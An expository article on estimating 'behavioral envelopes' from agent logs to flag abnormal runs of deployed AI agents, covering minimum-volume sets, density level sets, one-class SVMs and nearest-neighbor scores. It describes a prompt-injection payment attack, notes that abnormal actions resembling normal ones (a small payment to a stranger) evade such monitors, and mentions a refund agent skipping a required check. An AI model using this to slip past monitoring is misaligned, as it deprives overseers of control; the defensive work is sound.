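# Statistical estimation of behavioral envelopes for deployed AI agents

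## What is a behavioral envelope?

A behavioral envelope is a region, estimated from an AI agent's logs, that contains a stated share of the agent's normal behavior. If an operator sets that share at 99%, about 99 of every 100 ordinary runs should fall inside the envelope, and a run that falls outside is worth reviewing. The mathematics, much of it decades old, comes from nonparametric statistics, which estimates distributions without assuming a particular formula for them. Its use on AI agents is recent, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

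### Agents, runs and logs

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for somebody instead of only answering questions. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools. Sharif (2026), in the draft monitoring specification *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, counts software as an agent if it works with some autonomy for a user, an organization or another agent. An agent is deployed once it does real work, with real money or data at stake.

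An online shop lets an agent handle customer refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent calls one tool to look up the order, another to read the refund policy, a third to pay back $38 and a fourth to email the customer. Everything from the customer's message to the agent's email is one run, which research papers often call a trajectory. The shop has logged 5,000 runs that it believes are normal because no customer complained and spot checks found nothing wrong, but nobody has read all of them.

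A log is the record of a run. Sharif's sample entry for a single payment includes a timestamp, the agent's identity, the tool's name, the recipient, the amount, the duration of the call (142 milliseconds) and the outcome ("allowed"). Each entry also has a sequence number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so deleting a record leaves a visible gap.

Logs vary widely in how much of a run they record. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detection system for agents, uses only the input, output and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at a network gateway. It is limited to this data because a company often cannot see the prompts or internal reasoning of an agent it has deployed. Google's monitoring service for agents needs more, including captured prompts and responses, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*.

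Some companies would struggle to assemble 5,000 runs. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, just over 46% of whom could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. The research firm EMA ran the survey for Cequence Security, a vendor, so the figure warrants some caution.

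### From a run to a point

A region needs a space to sit in, and a log full of text and timestamps is not yet a point in any space. The rule that turns a run into a point is its representation. The simplest kind is a fixed list of numbers, called features. For the refund agent, the list might be:

- the refund amount in dollars
- the number of tool calls
- the number of different tools among them
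- the days between purchase and complaint
- the duration of the run in seconds

If the lamp came 12 days before the complaint and the run took 41 seconds, the run becomes the point (38, 4, 4, 12, 41). With only the first two features, one could plot all 5,000 runs, see a dense cloud of small refunds with a handful of calls each, and draw an outline around it. That outline would be an envelope. The same idea applies with five features, although nobody can draw the result. A representation may also describe the run as a sequence of actions or as a graph.

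Every representation of a run leaves out some information. For example, a run that pays $38 to the customer and one that pays $38 to a stranger can have the same values for everything in the list above, so no envelope defined on those values can distinguish them.

Envelopes can also describe different units of behavior. Sharif's draft models normal behavior with quantities like events per minute, cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. Most of these describe an agent over time (the draft recommends 24 hours and 90 days), while the refund features describe one run. An agent that makes 300 ordinary refunds in an hour would look strange by Sharif's measures but normal by the refund features.

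### Coverage, false alarms and detection power

Two customers can send the same complaint and get different runs, because language models usually choose their next step with some randomness and because tools return different answers. Customers also bring different problems. Statisticians describe this variety with a probability distribution P, which assigns a probability to each kind of run. The operator doesn't know P. It depends on both the agent and the work the agent is given, so if the shop starts selling furniture, P changes even though the agent is the same.

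If X is the point that a new normal run produces and C is the envelope, the coverage of C is P(X ∈ C), the probability that X falls inside it. The false-alarm rate is 1 − P(X ∈ C). Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms when traffic is high. A shop with 2,000 normal refund runs a day and an envelope with 99% coverage gets about 20 false alarms a day, and somebody has to look at each one.

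Detection power is the probability that a run of a given abnormal kind falls outside C. Each kind of abnormal run has its own distribution, Q, so an envelope has one coverage but a separate detection power for each kind. For example, an envelope over refund amounts and tool calls might catch nearly every run in which the agent gets stuck and pays the same customer fifty times, but it would catch almost none of the $38 payments to strangers. Logs of normal runs are enough to estimate coverage but contain no information about Q, which has to come from known incidents, staged attacks or assumptions.

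Sharif describes a hypothetical shopping agent that makes 95% of its payments through the processor Stripe, in amounts around $40, at about eight events a minute. An attacker slips instructions into text that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent tries to send $5,000 to a new recipient over a different payment channel, 15 times in 30 seconds. The channel, recipient and rate are all far from normal, which triggers an alarm. Few attacks would be easier to detect. A single $45 payment through Stripe to a new recipient would be harder to catch, because only the recipient would be unusual.

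Infinitely many regions have 99% coverage, so coverage alone does not determine which one to draw. A region that contains every possible run has 100% coverage but no detection power. The usual choice is the smallest region with the desired coverage, which statisticians call a minimum-volume set.

For the refund agent, the shop splits its 5,000 runs in two. It uses 4,000 to learn the shape of the region, in practice a score for how unusual any run is. It uses the other 1,000, the calibration runs, only to set the threshold on that score. For 99% coverage, it sets the threshold so that roughly ten of the 1,000 lie beyond it. Using the same runs for both steps would tend to make the shop overestimate its coverage, because a score tends to rate the runs it was fitted to as more ordinary than new ones.

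### Estimated and declared envelopes

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, defines anomaly detection as the search for departures from "normal or expected" behavior. Normal behavior can differ from expected behavior, if "expected" means what the agent may do. An operator can estimate an agent's normal behavior from logs of its past activity, and the result is an estimated envelope. A declared envelope instead sets out what the agent may do, which somebody has to decide and write down.

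The most explicit account of the declared kind comes from Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action, for them, is more than a piece of text: it has an operation, an object, a content, an actor, a tool and a time, since drafting an email and sending it are different acts even when the words are identical. An action belongs to the envelope if it passes four tests:

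D = {a : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

Here σ indicates whether the action fits the task as specified, ε whether it rests on admissible evidence, π whether it follows the permitted procedure, and ι whether the agent has the authority to take it. In their example, a travel agent rebooking a trip may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise, it must refer the matter to a person.

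Their paper is conceptual and reports no data, and both authors are executives at a company that builds agent systems. Still, the definition contrasts clearly with an estimated envelope. The $200 cap is set before the agent makes any bookings and stays at $200 however the agent behaves. An estimated envelope has to be computed from the agent's runs, so its boundary can move if the agent's behavior changes and the operator re-estimates it.

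A declared envelope can also involve probability. Armesto and Kolb allow for uncertainty about whether an action passes the four tests, and they require more confidence for more serious actions. This probability that an action is authorized is easy to confuse with coverage, which measures how often normal runs fall in a region. The two differ because a very common action may still be unauthorized.

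The wider literature uses similar terms for different concepts. Sharif uses "behavioural envelope" in the estimated sense when describing a thief who steals an agent's signing key and then acts unlike the agent. Google's patent *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses "behavioral volume" to mean a boundary within which the agent is free to pursue its goal. A separate layer measures how far the agent strays from its intended behavior.

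An action can be allowed and still fall outside the estimated envelope. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an inventory agent with a tool for listing stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. This breaks no explicit policy and may produce no error, but it is an unusual way to use the tool. The user could be a competitor copying the catalog or a clerk doing a stock check.

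The refund agent can also break a rule while staying inside its envelope. Suppose the shop requires a photo of the damage for any refund above $100, and the agent has skipped that check in 600 of the 5,000 runs. Nobody noticed, though a one-line rule that blocked these refunds when the photo was missing would have caught all 600. If the 5,000 runs are representative, 12% of the agent's normal behavior breaks the shop's requirement. An envelope with 99% coverage can leave out at most 1% of normal behavior, so at least 11 of those 12 percentage points fall inside it, whatever features and boundary the shop chooses.

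An operator has reason to keep both permissions and an estimated envelope. Permissions tend to be loose. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. In the EMA survey, only 32.7% of organizations gave agents the least access needed for the job, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no excess access. An estimated envelope can be much tighter than these permissions, so an operator can use it to flag permitted actions that the agent has never taken before.

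### Current practice

Security teams already use this idea, but they call a model of normal behavior a baseline. They have long kept baselines for people, so that a sign-in at an unusual hour from an unusual place attracts attention even when the password is right. Extending this to agents has proved difficult. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals in a survey published by the security firm Abnormal AI on November 5, 2026, said they could not establish safe baselines for agent activity.

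*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five respondents to the same survey rated their organizations very or extremely effective at baselining agents. Roughly half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins, and 43% expected agents to receive their largest investment in behavioral monitoring over the next two years. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, a team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

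Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these numbers. A month before the survey came out, it had a product in private preview that monitors agents for unexpected or risky behavior, according to *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026). The answers also seem inconsistent, since about 72% of respondents thought they were better prepared to spot unusual behavior from non-human accounts than from people, though they kept fewer baselines for non-human accounts. Self-ratings like these are decent evidence that companies want agent baselines, but they are a poor measure of how well any company's baselines work.

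The first stage of Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview as of September 2026, is close to an estimated envelope. Lightweight statistical models scan all of an agent's traffic and pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and judges whether something is wrong, and a further stage examines individual tool calls. Google Cloud analyzes the logs afterward, so the system does not slow the agent down, but it also cannot stop an action such as a refund before it happens.

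Sharif's draft proposes a common format that would let different vendors exchange logs and baselines. It is an Internet-Draft, a document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals may submit such drafts, and Sharif, who works at a company called CyberSecAI, is the only author of this one. It is not a standard. Under the IETF's standard notice, the August 2026 version may be cited only as "work in progress", and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

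Sharif's draft assigns each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen while building the baseline, and implementers choose how to weight the components. The draft does not specify what fraction of normal events should fall below any given score, though statistical methods could estimate it. A security team that raises an alarm at 0.8 therefore can't tell from the specification alone how many false alarms a day to expect.

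## Which region should count as normal?

Suppose the refund shop wants an envelope with 95% coverage. It could get one without any statistics by flagging every run whose duration in milliseconds ends in 00, 01, 02, 03 or 04. The last two digits of a duration are close to random, so this rule would flag about 5% of normal runs. But it would also flag about 5% of nearly every kind of abnormal run, so an alarm would not help the shop identify abnormal runs. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, makes the general point that a set chosen without looking at any data can have almost exactly the right coverage and still be larger than necessary by a fixed amount.

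The usual remedy, choosing the smallest region with the desired coverage, requires a way to measure size.

### The smallest region with a given coverage

The size of a region is measured with a reference measure, written µ. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) gives the usual choices: length, area or volume for numerical data, and the number of categories for categorical data.

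Let α be the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept, so the target coverage is 1 − α, and write P(C) for the coverage P(X ∈ C). A minimum-volume set is a region C* that solves this problem:

minimize µ(C) subject to P(C) ≥ 1 − α

Any region with a well-defined probability is a candidate, whatever its shape. If an agent handles many small refunds and some bulk returns but little in between, the smallest region may consist of two separate parts.

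The size of the smallest region depends on the coverage, and the function that gives this size is the generalized quantile function:

V(1 − α) = the smallest µ(C) among regions with P(C) ≥ 1 − α

Einmahl and Mason (1992), in *Generalized Quantile Processes*, defined such quantiles using a class of candidate sets, for example all boxes or all ellipses. Polonik (1997), in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, explains the name. If the candidates are only the half-lines that run up to some value t, and the size of a half-line is defined as t, then V(0.95) is the ordinary 95th percentile. For refund amounts, that is the amount that 95% of refunds don't exceed.

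### Density level sets

The definition of a minimum-volume set gives no hint about how to find one among infinitely many candidates. The density of P helps here. The density f(x) is the amount of normal probability per unit of size near x, for example per dollar of refund. For a chosen level λ > 0, the density level set is

L = {x : f(x) ≥ λ}

This region contains every point where the density of normal runs is at least λ. *Super-Level-Set Regression* and other recent work also call it the "highest density region".

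To see why L is the right kind of region, consider the excess mass of a region C, which is its probability minus a multiple of its size:

E(C) = P(C) − λµ(C)

The excess mass of a region C is its probability P(C) minus λ times its size. Because P(C) is the integral of f over C, the excess mass equals the integral of f(x) − λ over C. Points where f is above λ add to the total, and points where f is below λ subtract from it. The level set L contains all the points that add and none that subtract, so no region has a larger excess mass. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, also give the shortfall of any other region C, which is the integral of |f(x) − λ| over the points that belong to only one of C and L.

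It follows in two lines that L is the smallest region with its coverage. Take any region C whose coverage is at least P(L). Since E(L) ≥ E(C),

P(L) − λµ(L) ≥ P(C) − λµ(C)

and therefore

λ(µ(C) − µ(L)) ≥ P(C) − P(L) ≥ 0

So C is at least as large as L. In *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set*, Berthet and Einmahl (2020) imagine three statisticians looking for this region. One knows the level and maximizes excess mass, another knows the coverage and minimizes size, and a third knows the size and maximizes coverage. If they also know P, all three arrive at the same set.

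Every density level set is thus a minimum-volume set, and the converse is nearly true. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, state the link as a lemma, and they refer to Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues (2003), in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, for a proof. For features that vary continuously, each coverage has a level λ such that every minimum-volume set C* satisfies

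{x : f(x) > λ} ⊂ C* ⊂ {x : f(x) ≥ λ}

apart from differences of size zero. The outer two sets differ only in the points where the density equals λ exactly. For a bell curve those points have no size, so all three sets coincide and there is only one smallest region.

The exception is a density that is flat at the level λ. Rigollet and Vert give the example of a density that equals 1/2 everywhere between 0 and 1 and is lower elsewhere. At λ = 1/2, the set on the left is empty and the set on the right is the whole interval. Any part of the interval with a total length of 0.6 then gives 30% coverage, whether it is the left end, the right end or scattered pieces, and all of these regions are equally small. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, rule this out by assuming that the density is bounded and has no flat parts, which guarantees a unique smallest region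 with coverage of exactly 1 − α.

These results also show that 1/f(x), where f is the true density, is an ideal score for how unusual a run is. Any other score that rises as the density falls works equally well, because a threshold on it also produces a density level set. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same score for the related problem of predicting an outcome with a set of values. Among methods whose coverage holds for all exchangeable data (data whose order carries no information), the one that uses 1/f gives the smallest sets on average. In both problems, an operator doesn't have the true density and must use information from logged runs instead.

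### Choosing a coverage or choosing a level

Scott and Nowak argue that for anomaly detection, choosing the coverage is much more natural than choosing the level λ directly, partly because a value of λ is meaningful only relative to the units of µ.

Suppose the density of normal refunds near $38 is 0.02 per dollar. If the shop switches its logs to cents, the same density becomes 0.0002 per cent. With λ = 0.01, a $38 refund was inside the region before the switch and is outside it afterward, although nothing about the agent has changed. The smallest region with 95% coverage contains the same refunds in either unit. (A nonlinear change, such as taking logarithms, can alter even the smallest region. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) accordingly limits its own claim of optimality to the stated scale.)

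Scott and Nowak also consider a reference measure µ that is uniform over some range of possible behavior. Suppose the shop first sets the range at refunds from $0 to $500, and later extends it to $1,000. The density relative to µ doubles everywhere, so the region where it exceeds a fixed level tends to grow, but the minimum-volume set doesn't change.

Coverage also determines how many false alarms to expect from a given amount of traffic. With a fixed level such as λ = 0.01, someone must first work out the probability of the resulting region. Rigollet and Vert develop their theory for fixed levels. They call the choice of level critical but leave it outside the scope of their paper, and they note that a user can specify the probability instead.

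A level is the natural choice when the operator knows what share of runs is abnormal. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, treat µ as the distribution of abnormal runs and show that maximizing excess mass is equivalent to a classification problem. If abnormal runs make up a share λ/(1 + λ) of all traffic, the level set is the region that makes the fewest mistakes, counting a missed anomaly and a false alarm equally. A level of 0.01 would suit an agent with one abnormal run in every 101. Most operators, however, have no reliable way to find out this share.

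### An example with two Gaussian features

Take two features of a run that are independent and follow a bell curve, each standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) / 2π

which depends only on the distance from the center, so the level sets are disks. A disk of radius r has coverage 1 − exp(−r²/2). Setting this equal to 0.95 gives r² = 2 ln 20 ≈ 5.99 and an area of about 18.8.

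An engineer might instead put a separate limit on each feature, which produces a square. Because the features are independent, each must stay within its limits with probability √0.95 ≈ 0.975 for the square to cover 95% of normal runs. That requires limits of about ±2.24 and gives an area of about 20.0. This is the smallest square with that coverage, but it is 6% larger than the disk. Normal runs are about 12 times as dense at the middle of each side as at a corner, yet the square includes the corners and leaves out the points just beyond the middle of each side. A disk with the same area as the square would have a false-alarm rate of 4.1% instead of 5%.

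Ohn splits the extra size of any region into a part due to wrong coverage and a part due to wrong shape:

µ(C) − µ(C*) = (P(C) − (1 − α))/λ + shape term

The shape term is the shortfall in excess mass, divided by λ. The square has exactly the right coverage, so its shape accounts for all 1.2 units of extra area. The split is useful because moving a threshold can correct the coverage but not the shape.

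The generalized quantile function for this example is V(1 − α) = 2π ln(1/α). It equals 14.5 at 90% coverage, 18.8 at 95% and 28.9 at 99%, and each tenfold cut in false alarms adds 14.5 units of area. Its slope is 1/λ, a relationship Polonik gives for minimum-volume sets in general. Each equal increase in coverage therefore requires more area than the last, because the level λ falls as the region expands into places where normal runs are rarer.

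Correlation between the features would turn the disk into an ellipse. *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the same result for any density that has elliptical contours and does not increase away from the center.

With 20 independent Gaussian features instead of two, the smallest region with 95% coverage is a ball of squared radius 31.4. The best box has limits of about ±3.02 on every feature and about 170 times the ball's volume. The box's corners lie 13.5 units from the center, compared with a radius of 5.6 for the ball.

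### An example with tool-call patterns

The same definitions apply when the representation of a run is its sequence of tool calls. The natural reference measure is then a count, so the smallest region is the one with the fewest patterns. Suppose the refund agent's normal runs have these frequencies:

| Pattern of tool calls | Share of normal runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| look up, policy, refund, email | 62% | 62% |
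| look up, policy, email | 20% | 82% |
| look up, policy, policy, refund, email | 8% | 90% |
| look up, refund, email | 4% | 94% |
| look up, look up, policy, refund, email | 3% | 97% |
| look up, policy, refund, refund, email | 2% | 99% |
| ten other patterns | 0.1% each | 100% |

Four patterns can cover at most 94%, so 95% coverage takes five, and several sets of five qualify. The obvious choice is the top five, which is a density level set and covers 97%. Replacing the fifth pattern with the sixth gives 96%, and replacing the fourth with the sixth gives exactly 95%.

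All three are minimum-volume sets by the definition, but the last isn't a level set at any level, since it leaves out a pattern with 4% of runs while including one with 2%. The lemma fails here because individual patterns have positive probability, and no level set covers exactly 95%. Scott and Nowak's later results assume that the smallest region has exactly the target coverage, which can fail when volume is a count of patterns.

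The simplest solution is to add patterns from most to least frequent until the total reaches the target, and to accept the extra coverage. An operator who insists on exactly 95% could include the top four patterns and randomly accept one in three runs that show the fifth. Hypothesis tests use the same kind of randomization to reach an exact error rate, but a security team might struggle to explain an alarm that depends partly on chance.

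### What the smallest region is best at detecting

Suppose abnormal runs spread evenly, as measured by µ, over some large region B that contains every envelope under consideration. The probability that such a run lands inside C is µ(C)/µ(B), so

detection power = 1 − µ(C)/µ(B)

Among regions with coverage of at least 1 − α, the minimum-volume set has the smallest µ(C) and therefore the greatest detection power. Scott and Nowak describe it as the region where the most powerful hypothesis test of P against µ accepts that a run came from P.

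This is the only general sense in which a minimum-volume set is optimal for detection, and it is a narrow one. Suppose abnormal runs instead have a distribution Q with density g relative to µ. The argument about excess mass still works with Q in place of µ, and it shows that the best region is

{x : f(x) ≥ λg(x)}

The best envelope against Q keeps the points where f/g, the density of normal runs divided by the density of abnormal ones, is high. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, no region with at least as much coverage has more power against Q. This envelope matches a density level set of f if g is constant. Otherwise, the two agree only when ranking runs by f/g gives the same order as ranking them by f. This happens, for example, if both distributions are Gaussian with the same center and abnormal runs have twice the spread.

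In the two-feature example, the disk is the smallest region but the wrong choice for detecting a fault that raises the first feature by three standard deviations and leaves the second unchanged. The disk catches 77% of these runs, while an upper limit of 1.64 on the first feature catches 91% at the same 5% false-alarm rate, even though the region below that limit has infinite area.

Conversely, a big difference in volume may hardly affect detection. If abnormal runs are spread evenly between −6 and 6 on each of 20 features, the ball misses about six in a billion and the box about one in a million. Both catch practically all of them, even though the box has 170 times the volume of the ball. An envelope's shape matters far more for abnormal runs that resemble normal ones, and the optimality result gives no guarantee for those runs.

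Agent failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across possible runs. Four tools allow 1,364 patterns of up to five calls, so an envelope of five patterns would catch 99.6% of runs drawn evenly from them. But most of those patterns are nonsense, such as emailing the customer five times without looking anything up. A refund paid to a stranger would probably follow the most common pattern. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, warn that level sets can perform "arbitrarily poorly" when anomalies are far from uniform and overlap with normal data. They add that most work on the subject implicitly assumes uniform anomalies.

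The reference measure is therefore partly a guess about what abnormal runs look like. Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbor density estimates, use ordinary volume as the reference measure without making this choice explicit. An operator who mainly fears overpayment could choose a measure that weights large refunds more heavily. The smallest region under that measure would exclude more large refunds and keep more of the unusual small ones.

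Blanchard and colleagues offer a way to replace the guess with data. Suppose the shop has its vetted normal runs and also a batch of unreviewed runs, of which an unknown share π is abnormal. The density of the unreviewed batch is h = (1 − π)f + πg, so

h/f = (1 − π) + π(g/f)

As long as π is above zero, ranking runs by h/f gives the same order as ranking them by g/f, the ranking given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The shop can therefore train a classifier to tell vetted runs from unreviewed ones without knowing π or g. With enough data, this can reveal abnormal runs even where normal runs are dense, because the abnormal runs make that region denser in the unreviewed batch than in the vetted one. The method assumes that normal runs have the same distribution in both batches. If the shop started selling furniture between the two, the classifier would learn to flag furniture refunds.

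## How is the region learned from logged runs?

The density of normal runs determines the smallest region, but the refund shop doesn't know that density and has only the 4,000 runs it set aside for training. Four families of methods approximate the region from such a sample: a union of balls, a threshold on an estimated density, the one-class support vector machine, and nearest-neighbor scores.

All four methods rely on distances between runs, so the features need comparable scales. If the shop left refunds in dollars and tool calls as counts, a $10 difference in refunds would matter as much as ten extra tool calls. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is a common fix, although it gives every feature equal importance even if some should matter more.

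### A union of balls

The oldest and simplest of these methods comes from Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*. It puts a ball of radius r around every logged run and uses all the balls together as the envelope:

C = B(X₁, r) ∪ B(X₂, r) ∪ … ∪ B(Xₙ, r)

A new run triggers an alarm if it lies farther than r from every run in the log. The radius is the only setting.

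Suppose the refund amount is the only feature and the radius is $2. A $39 refund is inside the envelope because the log has many refunds near that amount. A $412 refund triggers an alarm if the nearest logged amounts are $405 and $420, even if the shop regularly refunds about $400. A radius of $10 would prevent this alarm, but because the same radius applies to both the dense and the sparse parts of the log, it would also fill any gap of less than $20 between two groups of normal refunds.

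As the log grows, the union approaches the support of P, which is the smallest closed region that contains all the probability. For this to happen, the radius r must shrink to zero. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), it must shrink slowly enough to stay much larger than n^(−1/d), where n is the number of runs and d is the number of features. The number of logged runs within r of a typical point is roughly proportional to nrᵈ, so under this condition that number keeps growing.

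Biau, Cadre and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for this method's error in *Asymptotic Normality in Density Support Estimation*, measuring the error as the total size of the parts that the union wrongly includes or leaves out. Even when that error is tiny, finer details of the shape may be wrong. For instance, *Estimation of surface area* (2020) notes that the number of separate pieces of the estimated region that a line cuts through doesn't generally converge to the true number.

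The bigger problem is that the support covers 100% of runs, which operators rarely want. The support of a bell curve is the whole space, so a perfect estimate of it would never raise an alarm. The method also draws a ball around every logged run, including abnormal ones. If one of the 4,000 training runs contains a $5,000 refund that nobody noticed, the envelope will include similar refunds.

### A threshold on estimated density

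A kernel density estimate replaces each ball with a smooth bump and adds the bumps up:

f̂(x) = (1/nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/h)

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. The envelope contains the points where f̂(x) is at least some threshold. A single bad run adds only one low bump, which a suitable threshold excludes.

Cadre, in *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, sets the threshold so that the region has the target probability under f̂. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, use an easier method in their experiments that avoids integrating f̂. They compute f̂ at each training run and pick the threshold that leaves the desired share of runs above it. For 95% coverage, the refund shop would leave the 200 training runs with the lowest estimated density out of the region.

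Cadre proves that the estimated region converges to the true density level set if the density is smooth, is not flat at the boundary, and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable speed. The proof also gives the size of the error. If L is the true region and λ its density level, the total size of the places where the two regions disagree is approximately

√(2λ ∫K² / (πnhᵈ)) × ∫ 1/‖∇f‖ over the boundary of L

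The second factor adds up 1/‖∇f‖ along the boundary, where ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the density. The error is therefore large when the boundary is long or the density falls slowly across it. If refunds become gradually rarer between $200 and $300, even a long log gives only a rough idea of where the cutoff should be. The cutoff would be much easier to locate if refunds abruptly became rare at $100.

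A bandwidth that is too small breaks the envelope into separate regions around individual runs, while one that is too large makes the envelope cover the gap between small refunds and bulk returns.

Setting the threshold on training runs instead of calibration runs overstates coverage most when the bandwidth is small, because each training run adds a bump to the estimated density at its own value. Suppose the log has one refund of $412, no others near it, and the bandwidth is $2. With bell-shaped bumps, the estimated density at $418 is about 90 times lower than at $412, so a new $418 refund looks much more unusual than the logged one, although the two are equally normal.

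Kernel estimates also tend to get worse as features are added. Thomas and colleagues drew 500 points from a mixture of two bell curves and compared a thresholded kernel estimate with their own method, a variant of the one-class support vector machine. The two performed similarly with two or three features, but the kernel estimate deteriorated much faster as more were added. The experiment stopped at eight features because volumes became too hard to compute. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott found that a thresholded kernel estimate did fairly well on their two-dimensional dataset but was not competitive on four others with 5 to 20 features. Both teams were promoting a rival method, but their results agree with what theory predicts for kernel estimates.

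### The one-class support vector machine

An envelope only needs the density to be accurate near its boundary, so estimating it everywhere is wasteful. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, proposed to look directly for a simple region that leaves out a chosen share ν of the probability. Their method, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), compares runs using a measure of similarity, usually

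k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²)

The similarity measure equals 1 for identical runs and is close to 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ determines what counts as distant. Using this measure is equivalent to mapping the runs into a space with infinitely many dimensions. The SVM searches that space for a flat surface that separates most of the runs from the origin by as wide a margin as possible.

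Thomas and colleagues also give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. It assigns each logged run a weight γᵢ by solving

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢγⱼ k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ γᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ γᵢ = 1

The envelope contains every x for which Σᵢ γᵢ k(x, Xᵢ) is at least ρ, a threshold that comes out of the same optimization.

Putting weight on runs that resemble each other increases the sum, so the solution shifts weight from the dense center toward the edge. Runs strictly inside the envelope get no weight. The runs with weight, called support vectors, lie on the boundary or outside it. With ν = 0.05 and 4,000 training runs, no weight can exceed 1/200, so there are at least 200 support vectors, and at most 200 training runs fall outside the envelope. At ν = 1, every run gets the same weight and the SVM reduces to a kernel density estimate, apart from a constant factor.

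The false-alarm rate converges to ν as the log grows. Thomas and colleagues also cite a proof by Vert and Vert (2006) that, for a well-chosen bandwidth, a version of the weighted sum converges to the true density, scaled by a constant and capped at a ceiling. The method therefore recovers any density level set whose level is below the ceiling. These are the levels that matter for an envelope with high coverage.

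The SVM can do much worse on a log of realistic size. Thomas and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two bell curves and tried to recover the smallest region with 95% coverage. With ν = 0.05, no bandwidth gave a good approximation, even though they picked the best one by comparing each result with the true region. Davenport and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on five datasets. On the two-dimensional one, the SVM's coverage averaged only 81%, with a reported spread of ±25 percentage points over 30 random splits of the data. On the other four, it averaged between 88% and 90%. Another method, which trains a classifier to separate the data from artificial points scattered evenly around them, averaged almost 90% on the two-dimensional dataset with a spread of only ±3 points, so the data weren't the problem.

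To address this, Thomas and colleagues fit the SVM with ν = 0.4, so that many more runs have nonzero weight, and discard the resulting threshold ρ. They then set a new threshold on the held-out 20% of the data and average the results over several random splits. In their simulations, this gave clearly better regions than the standard method.

Moving a threshold on a fixed score also makes the envelopes nested. In the standard method, changing ν means solving a new problem, so the 99% envelope may not contain the 95% one. A run could then trigger an alarm at the looser setting but not at the stricter one, which would be hard to explain to whoever reviews the alarms.

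Choosing σ remains difficult. Many values give the desired coverage, and the operator wants the one with the smallest region, which requires measuring the region's size. The usual method is to scatter random points over a box around the data and count how many land inside the region. With many features, almost no points land inside, and Thomas and colleagues advise against such measures above about ten features.

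### Nearest-neighbor scores

Nearest-neighbor methods score a run x by R(x), its distance to the K-th closest run in the log. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) also studies a variant that averages the distances to the K closest runs.

If R(x) is the distance from x to its Kth nearest logged run, the ball of radius R(x) around x contains K of the n logged runs, so the density near x is roughly K/n divided by the ball's volume. A large R(x) means a low density, so the points where R(x) is at most some threshold form an approximate density level set. With K = 1, this envelope is exactly the union of balls centered on the logged runs, with the threshold as their radius. With K = 20, a new run needs 20 logged runs within the threshold distance, so one overlooked $5,000 refund is not enough to admit others like it.

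Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, convert the distance into a proportion:

p̂(x) = the share of logged runs Xᵢ with R(Xᵢ) ≥ R(x)

A new run triggers an alarm if p̂(x) is below the accepted false-alarm rate α. With α at 5%, the refund shop would investigate a run if fewer than 200 of its 4,000 training runs were at least as isolated. Root and colleagues prove that if the density is smooth and K grows suitably with n, p̂(x) converges to the probability that a normal run falls where the density is no higher than at x. The envelope therefore approaches the minimum-volume set with coverage 1 − α. They see this direct link to the false-alarm rate as an advantage over the one-class SVM, whose settings are harder to relate precisely to that rate.

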